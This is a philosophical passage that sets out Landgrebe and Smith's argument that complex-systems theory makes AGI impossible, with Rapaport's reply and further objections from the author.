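Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can model the brain well enough to build AGI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which in outline is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
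3. This requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and researchers can't describe it by averages without losing essential information. They believe that no one can reliably predict what such a system will do next from its past data, and that the errors of any approximate model grow exponentially.

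Rapaport replies that they have shown only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics. To show that it is logically impossible, they would need a proof like Turing's about the halting problem, which they don't offer. They accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds of model, but they rule out the breakthrough they think AGI would need by citing physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whose doubts about such a discovery don't prove that it can't happen.

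This reply leaves open whether anyone will ever model a brain well enough, so it does little to show that AGI is feasible. Rapaport's other objection is stronger. People differ in intelligence, and a machine only has to fall within the human range rather than match one person exactly. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safer than a human driver without a mathematical guarantee against accidents.

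Exponentially growing errors make it hard to predict what a particular brain will do next week. But if two perfect copies of a brain were put in slightly different rooms, their behaviour would also diverge, and both would remain intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith's fourth premise therefore supports the claim about prediction, but it doesn't show that an imperfect model would be unintelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith's second premise also looks weaker now than when they wrote. According to Rapaport, they thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on most subjects without emulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these models still make mistakes no competent person would, but that is a much narrower claim than impossibility.

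Their argument, like Roli and colleagues', would rule out reaching AGI by simulating evolution, because they reject every way of reaching it in software.
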